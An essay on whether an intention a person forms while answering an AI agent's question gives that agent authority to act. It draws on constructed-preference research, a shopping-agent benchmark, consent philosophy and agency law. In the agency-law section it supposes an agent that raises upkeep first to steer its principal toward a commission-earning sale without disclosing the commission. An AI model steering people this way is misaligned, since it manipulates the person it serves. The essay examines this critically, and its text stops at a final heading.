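# Whether an intention formed in answer to an AI's question carries the principal's authority

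## What does it mean for an answer formed on the spot to carry authority?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, called its principal, often over many steps and with access to things like a browser, an email account or a bank. Agents have to ask their principals questions because most requests leave something open, such as which of two flights to book, how much to spend, or whether a cheaper substitute will do. Quite often the principal has no view until the question arrives and forms one in order to answer it, although people usually assume she already has a view and the agent just finds out what it is. A constructed answer is a reply that states an intention formed during the asking in this way. Whether the agent may act on such an answer depends on the answer's authority. An instruction has authority when it entitles an AI to act for the principal in a way it otherwise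 could not.

The question bears on AI alignment because a widely used definition of alignment depends on what the principal wants. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed that an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He later began calling this property intent alignment, for instance in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as she can to do what her employer wants. She may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect, and learning more would make her a better assistant without making her more aligned.

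Christiano also specified that he meant the definition *de dicto* ("about what is said") rather than *de re* ("about the thing"). Suppose an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. On the *de re* reading, the AI is misaligned, because buying apples is not what the operator wants. On the *de dicto* reading, it is aligned, because it was trying to do what the operator wants and was only wrong about what that was. This reading allows for mistakes about what the principal wants. But if she wants nothing in particular, the AI so far has nothing to aim at or be mistaken about.

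Under a further clause of Christiano's definition, an aligned AI also tries to do what the operator wants when clarifying the operator's preferences. It should decide whether to ask "apples or oranges?" by guessing how much the choice matters to the operator and how annoying the question would be, and by considering how sure it already is. This example deals only with whether to ask, but the clause is general enough to cover the order and wording of questions too. Christiano conceded that "what the operator wants" is an even more troublesome phrase than "trying", and he counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

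### Maya's house

In a hypothetical case, Maya's mother has died and left an empty house, and Maya asks an AI agent to deal with it. She has no view on whether to sell the house or let it to tenants. She will say "sell" if the agent first asks about money and upkeep, and "let" if it first asks about the family's use of the house. She is sincere either way, and the agent tells her nothing false. The agent happens to ask about money first, Maya says "sell", and the agent instructs an estate agent that afternoon. In one sense she has clearly authorised the sale, since she told the agent to go ahead. Yet if the agent had first asked about the family's use of the house, she would have authorised letting it and meant it just as much.

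This Maya is easy to confuse with two others. The first decided months ago to sell but never mentioned it, so the agent's question gets her to report a decision. The second cares a good deal about keeping the house in the family and would say so at once if somebody brought it up, but she doesn't think of it when the agent asks what she wants. This second kind of person is common. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to list their objectives for decisions that mattered to them. Across three studies, participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own. Good questioning can uncover the first woman's decision and the second's concern, but the Maya of the example had neither, at least about the house. All three might say "sell" in the same words, so the agent cannot tell from the answer alone which of them it is talking to.

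Researchers who measure values took a long time to distinguish preferences people already hold from those they form when asked. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) describes it as an article of faith in that field that people have reasonably well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can draw out without influencing them. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) argues that decades of experiments provide evidence against this. Slovic concludes that people mostly form their preferences in the process of being asked, because equivalent ways of asking can lead them to rank the same options differently. His claim concerns choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about homes.

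Maya presumably still has basic values that bear on the house, such as financial security and loyalty to her family, but she has no view about whether to sell or let it. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, say that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and must construct specific preferences from more basic values. As Maya does this, the agent's first question pushes her toward selling or letting.

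### How often people have no answer ready

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give some direct evidence of how often a person would have no answer to an AI's question. They criticize the people who build AI agents, and the tests for them, for assuming that a user can state all her preferences when asked. Someone buying her first hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, which affects the terrain she can safely walk on, and asking her about it won't help until somebody explains it.

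Their alternative model, CoPref (for "co-constructed preferences"), uses a distinction from economics. A shopper can state her preference about a *search* feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. With an *experience* feature, she knows what she likes only when she sees it. With a *credence* feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, she needs some technical knowledge to form a preference.

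To check the model against real people, Saracay and colleagues recruited 25 participants by word of mouth. Most were probably under 30, and only seven claimed to be very familiar with sweaters, which were the product in question. The participants filled in an online form and imagined that an AI shopping agent needed to learn what they wanted. The form went through ten features of a sweater: price, gender, intended style, belt or tie, shoulder style, collar, placement of any graphic, material, colour family and neckline. For each feature a participant could type an answer, say that she didn't care, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. Anyone who asked for help received it and then faced the question again. (Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, wrote the explanations.)

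All 25 participants asked for examples or an explanation on at least one of the ten features, and 44% asked for both at some point. Counting each pairing of a participant with a feature as one case, participants went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of those where they asked for an explanation. Gender was the only feature that all participants treated in the same way. Each of the others was easy for some and puzzling for others.

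The participants were few and young, and the purchase was imaginary, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The broader finding is easier to believe and probably extends beyond sweaters. It could apply less to a house, because people think ahead more about things that matter to them, but it could also apply more, because few people have had any practice disposing of a dead parent's home.

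Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which an AI agent talks to a simulated shopper. It has 100 shoppers each for clothes, films and books, all based on real people's purchases or ratings. The target is the last item that the real person bought, or rated at four stars or more. A language model plays the shopper, drawing only on the preferences she has formed by that point in the conversation. The agent gets up to five turns to ask questions, show examples or explain things. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. The pair succeeds if she picks the target.

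Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time on average when it started with a full list of the shopper's preferences. When the shopper had to form her preferences along the way, the success rate was 27.6%. With GPT-5.2, the success rate was 57.0% when plain questions could bring out every preference and 27.7% in the full version, where some preferences needed examples or explanations. The table gives the results for all five models that Saracay and colleagues tested. "Success" is the share of shoppers who picked the target, and "formed" is the average share of a shopper's preferences that she had formed by the end of the conversation.

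| Model | Clothes: success | Clothes: formed | Films: success | Films: formed | Books: success | Books: formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 46% | 21% | 28% | 6% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 54% | 46% | 40% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 36% | 35% | 24% | 11% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 31% | 15% | 19% | 1% | 18% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 48% | 23% | 21% | 8% | 19% |

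One problem was that shoppers could not always recognise the right item when they saw it. GPT-5.2 put the target among its five recommendations for 65% of the clothes shoppers, but only 56% chose it. Another problem was how the agents talked. None of the five agents volunteered technical explanations, so no shopper formed a credence preference. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm things they had already made clear, and it stopped after two turns in 37% of its conversations. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the agents' descriptions of example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Newer models may well do better, but the results suggest that how an agent talks to someone can greatly affect which preferences she ends up with.

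### What the study leaves open

The human study has a gap that matters for authority. Saracay and colleagues counted a preference as "unlocked" if the participant typed anything into the box after seeing the examples or the explanation, so a considered view about necklines counted the same as a word typed to reach the next page. The study also had no later round to check whether the preferences lasted.

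A preference formed while making a choice may not last. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, had 28 students rate features of a job, such as a long commute or a private office, before seeing any job offers. The students then chose between two offers, rated the features again, and rated them once more a week later. By the time of the choice, their ratings had shifted to favour the job they picked: its attractions looked better and its drawbacks mattered less. After a week, the researchers found no significant difference from the original desirability ratings. They repeated the experiment with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, grouping the students by which of the four jobs they chose. In three of the four groups, the shift had faded within 15 minutes.

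How far this applies to Maya is uncertain. With samples this small, failing to find a difference does not show that none remains. The students also leaned towards one job from the start, and Simon and colleagues describe the shifts as amplifying existing preferences, with no sign that they reversed anyone's. They expect changes to last longer when people meet something new and learn from it, which is closer to Maya's position, and they note that their students had nothing real at stake. The experiments show that people can choose sincerely, and with some confidence, at a moment when one option looks better to them than it did before or will soon afterwards, but they do not show that Maya's "sell" would be gone by the weekend. Simon and colleagues suggest that this effect could explain some of the regret people feel after a decision, which Maya would feel when the house was already on the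 market.

CoPref itself has a deeper problem. Its name implies that preferences are constructed, but the model assumes that the shopper has a target item in mind from the start, whether or not she is aware of it. The paper calls this target *x\**, and her preferred value for a feature *f*, written φ<sub>*f*</sub>(*x\**), is the value the target has on that feature. If the target costs under $50, then she wants to pay under $50. Only *S<sub>t</sub>* changes during the conversation. This is the set of features on which she has formed a preference by turn *t*, and it can grow but never shrink. The agent's questions therefore affect how many of the values φ<sub>*f*</sub>(*x\**) are revealed, but cannot change any of them. Two agents that question the same shopper in different orders may learn more or less about her, but they will never get contradictory answers.

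Maya gives contradictory answers, and CoPref cannot represent her. It fits the woman who cares about keeping the house in the family and needs a reminder, which makes it a model of discovery more than of construction. This design is reasonable, because a benchmark needs a right answer to mark against and a real purchase is a sensible place to find one. Saracay and colleagues also acknowledge that real preferences may be less stable than the ones in their model. The human study had no hidden target, but it cannot separate discovery from construction either, because the 85% may include people who discovered an existing taste and people who acquired one while looking at the examples. A study could try to tell them apart by showing two groups different examples of the same feature and checking whether their preferences diverged.

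### Three things authority could mean

Suppose Maya really had no view, and she says "sell". What the agent gains from her answer depends on what we take authority to be.

In its weakest sense, authority is permission. The house is Maya's, and an agent that put it on the market without asking would wrong her. Her answer removes that objection, much as a patient's consent removes the objection to surgery. People often give valid permission for slight reasons, and many would have refused on another day.

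A mandate goes further than permission because it makes the act the principal's own. Once the agent has signed with a buyer on Maya's behalf, she has sold the house. She owes the buyer the keys, and if her relatives are upset, she can't reasonably blame the software. Permission alone doesn't have this effect. If a man lets his neighbour cut across his garden, crossing it is still the neighbour's act.

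People also treat an answer as evidence of what is good for the person who gives it. The agent knows little about Maya's life, so her "sell" helps it judge which outcome would suit her. But Maya's sister might be a better judge of what would make Maya happy, and the sister's word still would not entitle the agent to sell anything. Authority therefore probably involves more than evidence, although evidence matters to how readily a careful agent should use the permission it has.

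Maya's answer depended on the order of the questions, which weakens it most as evidence of what suits her. If she would have said "let" had the family question come first, the agent learns little from hearing her say "sell". Her permission seems less affected, since she agreed to something that was hers to decide, and nobody lied to her or threatened her. Whether she gave a mandate is harder to judge, because making someone answerable for a sale seems to take more than their failure to object, and it is not obvious how much more.

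Physicians faced the same difficulty earlier. Slovic reports a 1991 argument by the philosopher MacLean about informed consent. In the traditional model, the patient delegates authority to the physician. In the newer, shared model, the physician gives information and advice, and the patient is mainly responsible for the decision. This respects the patient's autonomy and protects the physician against the charge of imposing an unwanted treatment. MacLean argued that if the patient's preferences form while the physician informs her, frames the options and asks for a reply, the rationale for the shared model collapses. MacLean concluded that physicians need a more involved and interactive process, in which they knowingly help the patient construct a preference without dominating her. Slovic adds that different justifications for a decision could be equally legitimate if the patient has thought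 them through. On that view, it might be fine that Maya could have reached either answer, so long as she gave it some thought.

### The sceptical argument

MacLean's worry carries over to AI as an argument in numbered steps.

1. An intent-aligned AI follows its principal's intention.
2. Often the principal has no intention on the matter until the AI asks.
3. In those cases the AI's question helps to produce the intention that she then states.
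4. So in those cases the AI follows something that it helped to make.

Taken by itself, step 4 is not very alarming. A waiter who asks "still or sparkling?" helps to make the intention that he then carries out, and nobody thinks that he has overstepped. To reach the conclusion that Maya's answer gives the agent no authority, the sceptic needs another premise, which is easy to leave unsaid:

5. An intention that an AI helped to make cannot give that same AI authority.

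The simplest reply denies premise 5 and holds that it is enough for the principal to endorse an intention, meaning that she accepts it as her own. On this view, if Maya says "sell" and means it, who prompted the idea matters no more than who introduced her to her favourite band. A stricter version requires her to have made up her mind and committed herself to selling, not just produced a reply. Its supporters can also object to premise 3 on the grounds that a question may be the occasion for a decision while Maya does all the deciding.

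Other philosophers think that an intention's origin does matter. They hold that an intention has authority only if it is authentic, meaning it belongs to the person because of its source or history. Instead of disputing premise 5, they can question how often premise 2 holds in the relevant sense. Maya had no intention about the house, but for years she has wanted things for her finances and family, and an answer that grows out of those wants is hardly the agent's product. This reply fails if her older wants support selling and letting equally well, and a defender of authenticity may then have to agree with the sceptic.

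A forward-looking alternative is to test for reflective stability. On this test, Maya's intention has authority if and only if she would keep it after informed and unhurried reflection, no matter who prompted it. If she would keep an intention that the agent prompted, premise 5 is false. An adaptive preference is one that a person's options or pressures have shaped, as when she stops wanting what she cannot have. This idea suggests a narrower replacement for premise 5, on which only some ways of shaping an intention deprive it of authority. The argument would then depend on whether an AI's question shapes intentions in one of those ways.

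Premise 1 can also be challenged. Christiano's definition is about what the principal wants, and Maya may have wants about how she is asked. Presumably she would not want an agent's choice of opening question to decide what happens to her mother's house. If an aligned AI has to respect that want too, then it has to respect at least one want that its question did not produce, and this puts some limit on how far it may shape her other wants. But she may have thought as little about how the agent should question her as she had about the house.

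There is also a practical reply, which accepts that questions help to form intentions and tries to limit the damage by reducing steering. Steering means choosing what to ask, or how to ask it, so that a particular answer becomes more likely. An agent could present money, upkeep and the family's use of the house to Maya together, and ask for her decision only after she had considered them all. It would still have helped her to form an intention, but its opening question would have had much less influence on which one she formed.

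## Does giving the answer authorise the AI by itself?

One reply to the sceptic is that authority does not depend on the intention behind an instruction. On this view, Maya authorises the sale by telling the agent to sell. Her earlier thoughts explain why she gave the instruction but do not affect whether she gave it, so the agent is entitled to act even if it helped to produce her intention.

People rely on something like this view all the time. If a woman lends her neighbour a ladder because he asked while she was in a good mood, he still has her permission to use it after the mood passes.

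### Changing what others may do by saying so

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, developed the best-known account of this ability in the 1970s and called it a normative power. Many acts change what people are allowed or obliged to do. If Maya moves to another city, she may owe taxes there, whether or not she thought about taxes when she moved. But when she promises to feed a friend's cat, she takes on an obligation, and people make promises in order to take on obligations. Roughly, Raz holds that an act exercises a normative power if it changes what someone may or must do, and if the reason for giving it that effect is that people should be able to make such changes on purpose, by acts they would normally perform only if they wanted the change.

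Maya binds herself when she makes a promise, whereas her consent releases someone else from a duty, such as the duty to keep out of her house. An instruction to an agent goes a little further than consent, because it gives an agent that has undertaken to work for her a duty to do as she asks, as well as permission to do it.

This account explains why slight or foolish reasons don't usually cancel a person's consent. If estate agents had to make sure that every seller had thought things through properly, owners would lose much of their control over their property to whoever did the checking. A defender can even accept the sceptic's fifth premise, that an intention an AI helped to make cannot give that same AI authority, because Maya had the right to decide about the house before the agent asked her anything, and she used that right when she spoke.

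Still, everyone agrees that the background to an instruction can matter. Maya's "sell" would not authorise the agent to sell if it had threatened her or lied to her, or if she had been too ill to understand what she was saying. The dispute is over what else can invalidate an instruction. The sceptic can appeal to Raz's account here. If consent counts because it gives people control over what happens to them, then an influence that takes away much of that control might also invalidate an instruction, even if it involves no threats or lies.

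### Saying yes and meaning it

Philosophers disagree about whether consent is something a person does or a state of mind she is in. On communicative accounts, such as Tom Dougherty's, a person consents by expressing her will to someone, in words or with a gesture. On mental-state accounts, which Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander have defended, she consents by having a certain attitude, such as a decision to drop her objection, and her words are only evidence of it. A man who silently decides that his neighbour may use his ladder has consented only on a mental-state account.

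Maya has consented on both accounts, because she said "sell" and intended the agent to sell. Mental-state accounts require her to have the right attitude when the agent acts, but in their basic form they don't restrict how long she has had it or where it came from. Appealing to Maya's mental state instead of her words therefore helps the sceptic little unless he adds a condition, such as Harry Frankfurt's idea that she must also want to be moved by the desire she acts on.

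The accounts do disagree about cases close to Maya's. In the sweater survey by Saracay and colleagues, a participant could type any word into a box just to reach the next page. That might pass as an instruction on a communicative account, but not on a mental-state account, because the participant hadn't decided anything. Suppose instead that Maya says "sell" on Friday and means it, but by Sunday her decision has faded, much as the students' job ratings did in the experiments on constructed preferences. On a mental-state account, the agent's permission has lapsed without either of them noticing, whereas on a communicative account it lasts until she withdraws it. The communicative account is much easier for an AI to follow, because the AI has her words but must guess at her state of mind. That convenience is a weak reason to think that Maya has consented.

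A sincere yes can also fail because of something the speaker doesn't know. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, discusses a case of Dougherty's in which Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis. The skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney is unwilling to store anything that belonged to a dictator. In one version Candace knows this history and keeps quiet, and in the other neither woman knows it. Courtney says yes in the same words and frame of mind both times. Dougherty holds that ignorance of a deal-breaker, a fact that would have decisively changed her decision, can defeat her consent even in the second version, where Candace is not to blame. Taylor argues that ignorance can undermine a person's consent while leaving her autonomy (roughly, her self-direction) intact, because consent has stricter requirements about knowledge than autonomy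 does.

Maya knows every such fact about the house, but she doesn't know that she would have said "let" if the agent had opened with a different question. She might well have hesitated if she had known. Philosophers have argued at length about the same kind of ignorance in medical patients.

### Survival rates and death rates

In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, physicians and graduate students to imagine they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many people out of 100 would still be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died. The table shows both versions.

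| Out of 100 people | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Of the people who read the survival figures, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality figures. Presumably ten deaths versus none sounds worse than ninety survivors versus a hundred. This is a framing effect, in which logically equivalent descriptions of the same options lead people to choose differently.

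The questions about upkeep and family visits draw Maya's attention to different considerations, rather than describing one fact in two ways. Both considerations are good reasons for deciding one way or the other, so she looks less irrational than a patient who reacts to the word "mortality". But both she and the patient give a sincere answer, and both would have given the opposite one if somebody had put the matter differently.

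The philosopher Jason Hanna argued in 2011 that framing effects are a serious problem for anyone who thinks consent matters in itself. A patient might agree to surgery if told it has a 90% survival rate, but refuse if told it has a 10% death rate. Her doctor happens to mention survival, and she agrees. If her actual answer settles whether he may operate, then whether he may operate depends on his choice of words, which Hanna finds hard to believe. We can't pick out one description as the one that counts, because both are accurate and relevant to her decision. She has agreed under one and is disposed to refuse under the other, so there are equally good grounds for saying that she has waived her right against the surgery and that she has kept it. Hanna also rejects relying on what she would have chosen in some hypothetical situation. He concludes that framing undermines consent and, more tentatively,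 that consent has no moral force of its own.

In *Consent's Been Framed* (2015), Chwang accepts Hanna's first conclusion about medicine but argues that the second does not follow. He compares framing with ignorance. A man who buys a bicycle without knowing how often cyclists get badly hurt has still validly agreed to buy it, but the usual view in medical ethics is that his consent to an operation is invalid if he doesn't know how often it goes badly wrong. Chwang suggests that the cases differ because more is normally at stake in medicine, and because doctors know far more about treatments than patients could easily find out. He thinks both reasons also apply to framing, since somebody on a medical team ought to know how descriptions affect patients. He concludes that doctors should try to get rid of framing, as they do with ignorance.

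That is harder than it sounds, and Chwang rejects three simple ways of doing it.

- A doctor could go by what the patient would have said if framing had no effect on her. But we have no way of finding that out, and in any case we normally want people's actual consent.
- He could give her both figures. But she may cling to whichever she hears first, so that "90% survival, 10% mortality" and the same figures in reverse become two new frames.
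- He could use a neutral format such as a pie chart. But someone has to choose its colours, and if red catches her eye, it will matter whether red stands for the living or the dead.

Chwang's own solution is debiasing, which means getting the patient to the point where she would give the same answer however the doctor had described the treatment. The doctor might explain framing effects and show her that the two figures are equivalent. Chwang also cites a study in which the effect disappeared from medical decisions when people used a short questionnaire to list the pros and cons of each treatment and the information that mattered most to them. If some patients remain susceptible after a proper explanation, he thinks a good-faith effort may have to be enough, as it may be for patients who never fully understand the risks.

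Chwang's test requires only that the patient's answer stay the same across descriptions. She need not have had a preference all along, although he often writes as if she had. Maya could therefore pass by thinking about money, upkeep and family together and settling on a view. But Chwang himself notes that the same patient might consent under every description if told to think like a scientist, and refuse under every description if told to think like an insurance agent. He replies that there is no evidence yet that this happens. That may be reassuring about a patient who firmly wants to live, but it is less reassuring about Maya. She has no view of her own to return to, so two equally careful questionnaires might leave her with different and equally firm answers.

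### Can consent depend on something trivial?

Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher, disagrees with Hanna and Chwang. In 2013 he argued that doctors may at least sometimes nudge patients towards a beneficial treatment while getting their consent. One of his arguments is that a patient who agrees because of framing has still actually agreed. She would have refused under another description, but a hypothetical refusal doesn't count as a refusal. Chwang replies that the same argument would make uninformed consent valid, since an uninformed patient has also actually agreed, and the refusal she would have given if informed is also hypothetical. Cohen also argues that informed consent exists to prevent coercion and deception, and framing is neither. Chwang thinks this assumes what it needs to prove. A man who exploits a drunk woman's agreeable mood has neither forced her nor lied to her, but her consent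 is still clearly invalid.

*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, by Samuel Director, gives the fullest defence of a position like Cohen's. Director starts by observing that people consent for trivial reasons all the time. They agree to plans with friends because they are in a good mood, or to sex because a new partner smells nice. He imagines a waiter who refuses to bring a customer the salad special because she would have picked the steak special if he had mentioned that instead. The refusal is absurd, because she still made a choice even though it depended on which special he happened to mention. Director concludes that Hanna's idea of consent is too lofty, and that consent can protect people's control over their lives even though they often exercise that control for silly reasons.

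Hanna could reply that the problem is influences that *ought not* to affect the decision, such as a mere change of wording. Director admits that this is more plausible, but he thinks it amounts to disregarding people's consent whenever they are irrational. As an anti-paternalist, he believes that competent adults have a right to be irrational without interference.

This last step seems weaker against Chwang than against Hanna. Calling a patient's agreement invalid gives nobody the right to do anything to her. The surgeon loses a permission and has to ask again or leave her alone. Interference becomes a danger when somebody declares a *refusal* invalid and then goes ahead. If Maya's "sell" were treated as invalid, the worst result would be that the house stays empty for another week while the agent talks to her again, which an anti-paternalist can accept.

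Director's examples are more persuasive for big decisions outside medicine. He points out that house purchases involve very high stakes and that estate agents very likely frame the loan rates they discuss, yet nobody concludes that their clients haven't consented. Maya's situation is uncomfortably similar. By Chwang's two criteria, her sale is more like surgery than a bicycle sale, because the stakes are high and whoever built the agent could find out how its questions affect people much more easily than she could. But if Chwang's standard applies to her, it probably applies to much of the property market. A defender of Chwang could accept this and say that the property market is held to too low a standard. Unlike a salesman, though, Maya's agent is supposed to act for her benefit. Director would answer that such a duty affects whether the agent behaves wrongly, but not whether she consents.

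### The argument from unavoidability

Some people object that framing is manipulative, whatever else it may be. Director has several replies. The most ambitious is that its wrongness doesn't matter if it is unavoidable. The argument runs like this:

1. A doctor has to describe a treatment somehow, and any description of its good and bad sides will push the patient one way or the other.
2. So if pushing her in this way is manipulation, the doctor cannot avoid manipulating her.
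3. If two actions are equally wrong in some respect, that respect gives no reason to choose one over the other.
4. So the doctor should choose between descriptions on other grounds, and the obvious ground is the patient's own good.

Director considers an objection based on a case from the philosopher Robert Noggle. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into somebody. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that hardly excuses this bump. Director replies that Jones should have bumped people harmlessly, or in a way that helped them. In his view, the case counts only against nudging people into harm.

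This reply is a substantial concession. If Jones can wrong his rival through contact that he could not have avoided altogether, an agent cannot defend its opening question merely by pointing out that it had to ask something; it has to justify the question it chose. The third step also requires the wrong to be *equally* present in all the options, which is doubtful. Director cites the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who finds little evidence that teaching people about their biases removes them. But if the effect is even somewhat smaller under some ways of asking, the agent has a reason to prefer them. Presenting money and family to Maya together is presumably one of those ways.

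The argument fits Maya worst at its fourth step. Director defines a patient's good as the medical option that best achieves what she wants. That gives clear guidance if the patient wants to live and surgery would save her. But Maya has no desire about the house that either selling or letting it would better achieve. An agent that tried to follow Director's advice could steer her only by relying on its own opinion of what suits her, and it would then be making the decision it was supposed to ask her about.

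Director also has an argument that doesn't depend on the doctor's good intentions. He thinks that if an evil doctor used framing to steer a patient against her own interests, she would still be autonomous, in the sense that nothing had corrupted the process behind her decision, and the doctor's conduct would be wrong for other reasons. If so, Maya's permission stands whatever the agent intended. But Director assumes that whatever leaves autonomy intact also leaves consent intact, and Taylor denies that the two go together where knowledge is concerned. Director separately argues that doctors need not tell patients about framing, since knowing about it wouldn't change its effect. That is an empirical claim, and the questionnaire study that Chwang cites suggests that some ways of getting patients to think do change the effect.

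### When the description is a clue

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that equivalent descriptions often carry different information. Both sides of this dispute mostly assume that they don't, and that a person who responds to the difference in wording is therefore responding to nothing. But people are more likely to call a container "half empty" if it used to be full, and more likely to describe a new treatment by its survival rate if that rate is higher than the old treatment's. A listener who hears "90% survival" can therefore reasonably guess that the treatment is better than the alternatives.

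Listeners do seem to reason this way. In one of the studies that McKenzie and colleagues review, people thought a treatment was relatively effective when they read about it in terms of survival. In another, from 2017, the framing effect shrank when the researchers blocked such inferences. Defaults work similarly. People who learned that policymakers had made organ donation the default were more likely to infer that the policymakers thought donation was a good idea. Participants who imagined setting the default themselves tended to choose donation if they were willing to donate.

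This helps the defenders of consent against Hanna. If the patient can learn something about the treatment from the doctor's choice of words, her answer depends on something less trivial than he supposes. But it also counts against Director's argument that framing cannot deceive because neither description contains information that the other lacks. If listeners reasonably draw conclusions from the choice between them, a doctor could mislead a patient with an accurate figure, for example by quoting the survival rate of an operation when the alternatives have higher ones.

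Maya may likewise take the agent's first question as a hint. If the agent opens with money and upkeep, she may assume it has looked into the matter and found that money is the main issue. If it has, and the roof will soon need replacing, she would be sensible to give money extra weight. But in the example the agent just happened to ask about money first, so she would be taking advice that nobody meant to give her. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that such cues can mislead as well as inform, and that people largely overlook whatever they don't attend to. They also point out that forming a preference on the spot is not irrational in itself. It depends on whether the person forms it reasonably, and Maya could have done so only if the order of the questions meant what she thought it meant, or didn't influence her.

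### What the law asks of human agents

Courts have long had to decide when one person has authorised another to act for them. The most convenient summary of the American rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a guide to the case law written by judges, lawyers and academics. Its rules concern relationships between persons, so they apply to Maya's AI only by analogy.

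Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to do so, and that belief is in line with what she has communicated to it. Under section 3.01, her communication creates the authority if the agent reasonably understands it as assent. Neither section sets a condition on when or why the principal formed her wish, so a human agent who heard Maya say "sell" would have actual authority to put the house on the market. This is close to the communicative account of consent, but section 3.09 adds that authority ends if circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent, even if she has said nothing. An agent that saw Maya weeping over photographs of family Christmases in the house might need to check with her before signing anything.

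Open Casebook's *Agency Law* reproduces a section on how agents should interpret what their principals tell them. If the agent knows what the principal meant, it should go by that. Otherwise it should read her words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances it has notice of and its duty of loyalty to her. An agent that knows how much its questions affect people arguably has notice of a relevant circumstance, but the section is about what the principal's words mean, and the meaning of "sell" is not in doubt.

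Some laws require a principal to sign a document as evidence of her agent's authority. If such a law covers the sale of Maya's house, then under section 3.02 of the Restatement the sale does not bind her without that document. She may still be unable to object that it is missing if something she communicated led a buyer to reasonably believe that the agent had authority, and he relied on that belief to his detriment. A word typed into a chat window might not meet the signature requirement. The requirement is meant to supply proof, but it would also give Maya a second chance to think about whether to sell.

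Once an agent has authority, it must also act loyally for its principal's benefit, and section 8.11 of the Restatement requires it to make a reasonable effort to give her facts that she would want to know or that bear on its work. These duties are largely separate from the question of authority. An agent who forgot to tell Maya that a tenant was waiting to move in could owe her compensation, even though he had her permission to sell and the buyer keeps the house.

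Disclosure matters much more when the agent has a conflict of interest. Suppose the company behind Maya's AI earns a commission on sales but nothing on lettings. Under section 8.06, her consent excuses conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty only if the agent acts in good faith, discloses the material facts it knows or should know, and otherwise deals fairly with her. How the agent obtained her answer is therefore legally relevant here. If the agent raised upkeep first because doing so leads to sales, and did not disclose the commission, it could not rely on Maya's agreement to excuse its conduct.

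The standard is also demanding for ratification, where the principal approves an act after it has happened. According to the definition quoted on the American Law Institute's page *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*, the act then takes effect as if the agent had had actual authority. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, an instruction that federal judges on the American west coast can give to juries, requires the principal to have consciously decided to approve the act while knowing all the relevant events. The California Civil Code's *Section 2314* lets a person undo a ratification given with imperfect knowledge of the material facts. If the AI had sold the house without asking, Maya's "oh well, fine" would bind her only if she knew what she was approving. It isn't obvious, though, that the order of an agent's questions is a material fact, because it is a fact about Maya's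 decision and courts have mostly had facts about the deal in mind.

The contract law doctrine closest to Maya's problem is undue influence, which covers unfair persuasion by someone who dominates the victim, or whom she is entitled to trust with her welfare. A contract made this way is voidable, meaning that it stands unless the victim chooses to have it set aside. This possibility is useful because the philosophers mostly write as if consent must be either valid or invalid. Maya probably trusts her agent with her welfare, but a court would struggle to find unfair persuasion in an innocent question about upkeep. It would find it much more easily if the agent had chosen the question to get a sale.

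Law is an imperfect guide to the moral question, because courts have to protect buyers who acted in good faith and need rules they can apply without a psychologist's help. Still, these rules have survived many disputes between agents and principals. Under them, ordinary instructions are sufficient, and courts don't inquire into where the principal's wishes came from.

### Mrs. Jones's plea

Lawyers face the problem in a purer form, because they often have to explain a choice to a client and then carry out whatever she decides. In *Lawyer Advice and Client Autonomy* (1991), the legal scholar William Simon describes such a case from his own practice. Mrs. Jones had to decide whether to accept a plea offer in a criminal case, and her decision changed with the way her lawyers presented the choice to her.

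When Simon's article reappeared in a book in 2000, its abstract began with the influential view that a lawyer's most basic function is to enhance the client's autonomy. On this view, she does so by helping him understand his situation as fully as possible while keeping her own opinions out of it. Mrs. Jones's case is awkward for this view. If the presentation alone can change the client's mind, a lawyer can keep her opinions to herself and still greatly influence the result. What she mentions last or dwells on may influence him as much as a recommendation, and he is less likely to notice it and argue back.

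In American practice, the client decides how to plead, so Mrs. Jones's lawyers were entitled to act on whichever answer she finally gave. Few people would deny that they had authority to tell the prosecutor her decision. The case is troubling because of how they treated her, and *The Case of Mrs. Jones Revisited* (Spiegel, 1997) discusses it under the heading of paternalism and autonomy in counselling.

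Unlike Maya, who heard one question and answered it, Mrs. Jones heard her options more than once before she gave her final answer, so she could compare the two presentations. But a second presentation is a safeguard only if the adviser would have offered it whatever the client said the first time. A lawyer who reopens the matter only when she dislikes the answer can steer a client without saying anything inaccurate.

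### What Maya's agent gains

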